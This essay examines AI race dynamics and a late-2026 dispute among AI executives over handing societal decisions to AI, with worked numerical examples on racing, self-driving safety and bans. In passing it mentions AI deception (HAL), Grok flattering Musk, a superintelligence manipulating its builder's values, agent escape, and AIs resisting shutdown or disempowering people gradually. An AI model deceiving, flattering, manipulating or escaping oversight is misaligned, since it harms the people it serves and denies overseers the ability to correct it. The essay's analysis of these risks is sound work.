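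The story of HAL is a decent argument against training a model to deceive people. It does not show that an honest model would be kind, since an AI can accurately predict what hurts people and still do it. Curiosity is even less of a safeguard, since biologists are curious about mice and still kill many of them in experiments. Musk told The Economist that the idea came from his "biological neural net", meaning his intuition.

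Musk also told Isaacson that people should post fewer stories like *The Terminator* online and more hopeful ones, perhaps about AI as a friendly assistant or a gardener, because models learn from everything on the internet. If that is right, anyone who writes in public has some influence on AI's values without having to win a race to build it, which weakens the argument for building first.

The premise also requires the values to last, through later training and perhaps through generations of AI that design their own successors. Nobody has shown that they would. Musk's company has not always managed it with a chatbot. Grok has posted racist material, called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler and flattered Musk to a suspicious degree, as Landymore recounts. These failures do not refute the premise, because a builder's choices may have helped to cause them. They are a reason to doubt that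 this builder gets the values he intends. And if Musk could fall for a superintelligence's arguments, as he wrote in October, the AI might end up changing his values before he had finished setting its own. (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence that such a persuasive system exists.)

Critics also reply that his argument feeds the race. Kurir's *Mask upozorava da AI ljudi neće moći da kontrolišu* observes that every company that speeds up puts pressure on the others to do the same, and that safety then becomes a side issue. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that by hurrying, a company raises its chance of finishing first from *a* to *b*. The outcome is good with probability *p* if it wins and *q* if a rival does, but the hurry lowers both probabilities by *d*. The overall chance of a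 good outcome then changes by

(*b* − *a*)(*p* − *q*) − *d*

In an invented example, hurrying raises a company's chance of winning from 10 to 30 per cent, and its AI would turn out well 80 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for its rivals' AI. The gain from hurrying is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. If hurrying also makes everybody's AI even 3 points less likely to turn out well, the company has made the world more dangerous while trying to make it safer. Rivals who believe the same about themselves will hurry too, so nobody's chance of winning will change much and only the loss *d* will remain.

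Musk therefore needs to believe that his AI would turn out much better than anyone else's. He may believe this when he compares it with the AI of OpenAI, whose leader he distrusts. But he told The Economist that Anthropic was the leader in AI, that Amodei was very principled, and that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector". If he means that, humanity would gain little from his overtaking Anthropic, though he may have other reasons to try. Hetzner (July 2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that even if AI turned out badly, Musk would want to be there to see it.

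## The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Elon Musk expects people to lose control of AI whether they want to or not. In November 2026, other executives argued about whether people should deliberately hand some decisions to AI systems, and how much a society can delegate before it stops governing itself.

### Altman, Ball and Wang

Sam Altman had been talking about human agency for months. In May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them (Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). On a podcast in August he mocked AI companies that offer the public cures and cheap goods in exchange for its autonomy, in a parody that opened with "dear peasants" (The Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). He later told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things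 happening", such as scams and hacks, in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* adds that he would not accept a serious loss of control to AI.

Castro reports that at The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Altman also said that month that curing cancer in exchange for all agency, control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch".

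Altman often uses "agency" to mean what one person can do with AI, such as start a small business. This is different from human authority, since millions of people could run businesses with AI agents in a country whose government had stopped making its own decisions.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team and used to advise the White House on AI, was more concerned with institutions. He turned a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October into an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which carries a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories better than people can, even people who use AI. Human managers slow this company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand decisions to the AI. In his scenario, if this happens across the world economy, people lose their dominant role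 in commerce and then, increasingly, in politics.

Ball uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that human primacy will end. He told Axios that this expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Others can't easily verify a consensus that people mostly leave unspoken, and Ball works for a competitor of the company that Axios later linked to the expectation.

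On 22 November, two days after the Anthropic researcher announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. He criticised a "lazy" assumption in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." TheWrap quotes the post at length in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

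Wang also wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are. If he is right, avoiding a handover means not building such a system, or at least waiting. He asked the whole industry to leave its "default path" but did not say whether Meta was on it, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. Fithian would immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate an international deal with China.

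Wang replied to his critics the next day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He cited Meta's delay of Muse and Mark Zuckerberg's proposal that developers devote most of their computing to people's own goals. The proposal would at least change what a company does, but it is addressed to all developers and does not commit Meta to going first.

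### The Axios report and Amodei's answer

On 25 November, Madison Mills of Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said a consensus had formed among "some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She does not say how many employees hold this view. Mills also cites a years-old slide, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She does not say who wrote it or whether the company ever adopted it.

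Mills writes that Dario Amodei "and others" believe that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person. She quotes four of his earlier remarks, but none in which he says this. Amodei replied the same day (already 26 November in Asia) in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces.

| Subject | Earlier remark | Post of 25 November 2026 |
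|---|---|---|
| Safety | February 2026, to The New York Times: in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" | Does not mention the remark; says automating tasks such as driving will save many lives but has downsides |
| Weapons | February 2026, to CBS: fully autonomous weapons may one day be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first | Calls it absurd to cite the remark as a difference from other companies |
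| Research | November 2024, on a podcast: AI systems will lead research groups and order people around | Does not mention the remark; wants human supervision when AI builds frontier models, and caution when it does safety research |
| Economy | 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: AI systems might distribute resources to people | Cites the essay's section on democracy, but not this passage |

The remarks on research and the economy are weaker evidence when read in context. Amodei said the AI systems would be "the PIs" (principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories). AFP's report on the dispute leaves those words out, which makes a prediction about laboratories read as one about society. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the economy in which AI systems hand out resources is one of several possibilities, alongside a universal basic income. Amodei adds that the AI's judgement would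 ultimately derive from human values.

The remark on safety is harder to explain away, because "life-critical" decisions could include allocating intensive-care beds or ordering an evacuation, as well as braking a car. Amodei told The New York Times that society would need time to adapt, and Mills notes that Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Amodei has not said publicly how to identify these cases.

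AFP reported, in a story The Straits Times carried, that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. This is true of the remarks about safety and research, but he did address the one about weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models that way.

He clearly denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI, calling the suggestion "absurd", and he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes faster or better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he applied the same argument "word for word" to government by AI.

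Amodei pointed to several essays as evidence that he had always thought so. In them, he supports democratic control of AI and warns against AI companies seizing power. By his own account, the essays rule out government by AI only "by implication". However, nothing Mills quotes shows him asking for AI to govern, and her unnamed sources are evidence about some of his staff rather than about him. Axios told Newsweek that it stands by the report.

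Both sides had commercial reasons to take part. Altman made his DealBook remarks the day before Anthropic listed its shares, and also said there that he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). A week later, the shares fell below their price on the day of the listing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). With new public shareholders, Anthropic had a strong reason to dispute a report that its staff wanted to hand control of the world to an AI.

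*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans about human control. Musk had recently repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, rejected a handover on religious grounds. He cited Genesis in an interview with Axios that week and argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His argument doesn't depend on how well AI performs.

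### When a machine drives better

Mills reports that people who favour handing over some decisions to AI usually start with the example of self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show automated cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all, because refusing the safer driver leads to more deaths.

Traffic kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. If automated cars replaced every human driver and halved the death rate, they would save about 20,000 lives a year. A needless ten-year delay would mean about 200,000 more deaths.

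The argument only works if somebody has measured the difference, and that takes a great deal of driving. Suppose that a fleet of automated cars is exactly as deadly as ordinary traffic. The chance that it nevertheless gets through *m* hundred million miles without killing anyone is

e^(−1.2*m*)

This falls to 5 per cent when 1.2*m* is about 3, so *m* is about 2.5. A fleet therefore needs about 250 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95 per cent confident that it is safer. A major software update could change how the cars behave and make some of that evidence out of date. Injuries are more common than deaths, so counting them would produce a result sooner, but a car that avoids minor collisions might still handle the rare deadly ones badly.

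Once automated cars have driven enough miles, the case for them is very good, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and insurers and the police count the crashes. People give up control only of the steering wheel. Passengers still choose where to go, legislators still set the speed limit, and regulators can take a faulty model off the road.

Even if AI drives better than people, banning human driving requires a further argument. Some people like to drive, and Amodei himself lists human preference among the reasons not to automate a task that AI does better. But a reckless driver endangers other people, so this preference counts for less on a motorway than on a private racetrack.

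### Why governing is different

A car has done its job if it arrives without a crash, but there is no equivalent test for a government. Suppose an AI system calculates that closing 40 small rural hospitals and spending the money on ambulances would save 300 lives a year but leave 60,000 people living more than an hour from a maternity ward. Both figures may be right, but the system cannot use them to determine how many lives should outweigh how much distance, because voters disagree about that and no future measurement will prove one side wrong.

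A designer could choose a measure, such as life expectancy, and tell the system to maximise it. The designer would then have made the political decision, and the system would only carry it out.

Even a perfectly accurate AI system would lack voters' consent. In 2025, after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using AI for advice in his work, critics replied that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) called this the slow, voluntary ceding of democratic responsibility that Altman fears. That seems harsh, since prime ministers also take advice from unelected officials, and voters could still remove Kristersson. But voters can read an official's published advice and question the minister who relied on it, whereas they cannot easily find out why a commercial model recommended one policy over another.

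Jury trials are a good test of the argument that AI should decide because it would decide better, since a verdict is either right or wrong about whether the defendant did it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, accepts that AI would be more accurate than typical juries but still opposes replacing them. He argues that a jury exists to check the system and protect people's rights, and that a country that mainly wanted accuracy would rely on judges. He would let jurors question an AI and overrule it, as long as they did so deliberately. The economist Robin Hanson, whom he quotes, adds that powerful people would press the companies that make the AI to slant it.

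In an October essay for The New York Times, Ezra Klein sets aside the question of whether AI is competent. He imagines that Americans could press a button that made China by far the most powerful country in the world. They would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they would barely understand what was happening at the frontier of science or geopolitics, and could never take their power back. He then replaces China with AI. Someone who would refuse the first bargain needs a reason to accept the second. One possible reason is that an AI, unlike China, might have no interests that conflict with people's, but nobody can yet verify that.

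Elected politicians don't have to make every public decision themselves. Many parliaments let an unelected central bank set interest rates. Parliament chooses an inflation target, the bank publishes its results, and parliament can change the law if it dislikes them. An AI system could do a similar job under similar conditions. Those conditions matter more than whether the decision is public or private, and they are not met if nobody left in the finance ministry understands interest rates.

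### Many small delegations

Amodei's distinction between automating tasks and governing works well for a case in which a parliament votes to let an AI rule, but less well for a handover that nobody votes for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe this second danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI rebelling or seizing power.

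Their argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people for two reasons. One is explicit control, such as voting or refusing to buy a product. The other is that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An institution that treats these people badly enough runs into trouble, even if they have no formal say.

AI can weaken both kinds of influence. When a company no longer needs its workers, a strike loses its force. Wages then make up less of the economy, so consumers have less to spend and companies have less reason to please them. Companies with great wealth and few employees can influence politics and culture, and voters form their opinions from material that AI systems wrote. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in the others, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be effectively irreversible.

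Ball (2026) makes the same point about the state in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. A government that taxed data centres and ran its offices with AI could do without much of the public's cooperation, and people would lose their bargaining power even if the constitution stayed the same.

Competition explains how this could happen against most people's wishes. Take an invented market in which the owners of 90 per cent of the business insist on keeping human managers, and their companies grow 5 per cent a year. The other 10 per cent let AI systems run everything and grow 30 per cent a year. The automated companies have half the market once

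(1.30 ÷ 1.05)^*n* = 9

which gives *n* ≈ 10.3 years. Nine owners in ten chose human management, and half the market ended up without it. If the automated companies grew only 10 per cent a year, the same change would take about 47 years, which is long enough for a legislature to notice and do something.

The speed of automation matters because slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, would leave time to respond. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems, and they reject the idea that technology determines its own future. If they are right, each delegation to AI creates jobs for people who supervise it. Their prediction would fail if the work became too fast or too difficult for supervisors to follow, which Wang expects in nearly every field.

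An online reply, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the premise that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and asks whether the decline began long before AI. Someone who lost a job because of a distant shareholder's financial decision may not feel that people were in charge before AI. But a shareholder is a person who needs customers and whom the law can restrain. If earlier institutions had already weakened people's influence, people would be less able to resist losing more of it.

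Amodei accepts some limits that would help. He wants to restrict how far AI builds its own successors, and would slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. But he writes that there should be no single decision-maker, and that individuals should settle some of these questions through their choices as consumers. Gradual disempowerment happens through such choices, as customers pick cheaper services and managers pick faster systems without any of them deciding whether people should keep running the economy.

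The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of Ball's October lecture, reports that he wants clearer constraints on the power of AI systems, knowledge about AI restricted to a trusted few and, perhaps, a nationalised industry. He would use agreements and incentives instead of direct regulation, to avoid driving development underground. The critic objects that this would leave a handful of companies, presumably including OpenAI, with a monopoly. If the account is accurate, Ball's proposals would risk the concentration of power that in August he called the most serious long-run danger from AI.

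### Whether "human control" is only a slogan

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat phrases such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products.

He has a point about products. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all sell agents that complete longer and longer tasks without a person approving each step. Mowshowitz describes Claude Duet, a new Anthropic product, as the company's answer to proactive agents such as Muse. Proactive agents start work without being asked, so "just a tool" describes them poorly, whichever company makes them.

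The companies' published rules for their models also overlap. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts a high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that humanity should be in control of how AI is used, and bars models from pursuing aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. These rules mostly protect technical control, so a model that never resists its operators can still replace every official in a ministry if the operators ask it to.

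The documents differ on the future. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people gain reasons to trust them, though it urges extreme caution before giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back. Critics can fairly read this as openness to a partial handover. It is also compatible with Amodei's post, since people remain in charge if they can withdraw the permissions they add.

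OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Like the training pauses and outside evaluators, this makes it less likely that an agent will escape, but it doesn't keep customers from delegating too much to an agent that works properly.

Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. But Anthropic told investors in the filing for its listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each new Claude speeds up work on the next. Engineers may still choose the goals and review the code. Neither statement includes a standard for how much a person must understand before supervision counts as meaningful.

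Amodei's call to govern AI democratically can also be a slogan. According to Mowshowitz, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

A company could show it meant what it said by giving up revenue. It could refuse to sell a system that decides benefit claims unless a trained official can understand and reverse each decision, or publish how often its customers overrule their agents. Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons cost it revenue, but it concerned only one kind of decision. None of the companies has announced a general rule about which public decisions its models may not make.

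### What a permanent ban would cost

Some politicians want to resolve the dispute by stopping the technology. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. The bill would still allow today's AI for driving cars and searching for new drugs, provided regulators could define the threshold for superintelligence.

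A permanent ban on letting AI make important decisions would be broader and do more harm. It would let the 20,000 avoidable road deaths in the earlier example continue permanently. It might also make a deteriorating patient wait for a doctor to approve a change in treatment that an AI could have made. A legal requirement for human approval can also be nearly useless. If an official has to approve 900 recommendations an hour, or one every four seconds, the official takes the blame for decisions the AI is making. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

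A temporary ban has a better justification, because waiting allows people to learn. Suppose that delegating a decision would save *g* lives a year. There is a probability *p* that the system has a hidden flaw that would eventually cost *L* lives, and another year of testing would reveal an existing flaw with probability *r*. Waiting a year saves more lives than it costs if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *g*

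With invented numbers, let *g* be 20,000, *p* 1 per cent and *r* 10 per cent. If nobody could reverse the delegation and a flaw would kill 100 million people, waiting would save 100,000 lives on average and lose 20,000, so caution makes sense. The same caution would be a serious mistake for cars if a regulator could recall the system after a flaw had killed 50,000, because waiting would then save only 50 lives on average and still lose 20,000.

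The case for waiting also weakens as testing continues. In the irreversible example, waiting stops being worthwhile once another year of testing has less than a 2 per cent chance of revealing a flaw, or sooner if a run of clean tests has made a flaw less likely. By this reasoning, even a very dangerous delegation should eventually go ahead.

Amodei's argument about autocracy leads to a different conclusion, that a finding that an AI has no flaws would not be a reason to let it govern. If people lose something valuable when they stop governing themselves, however well the AI performs, then testing can never remove that loss.
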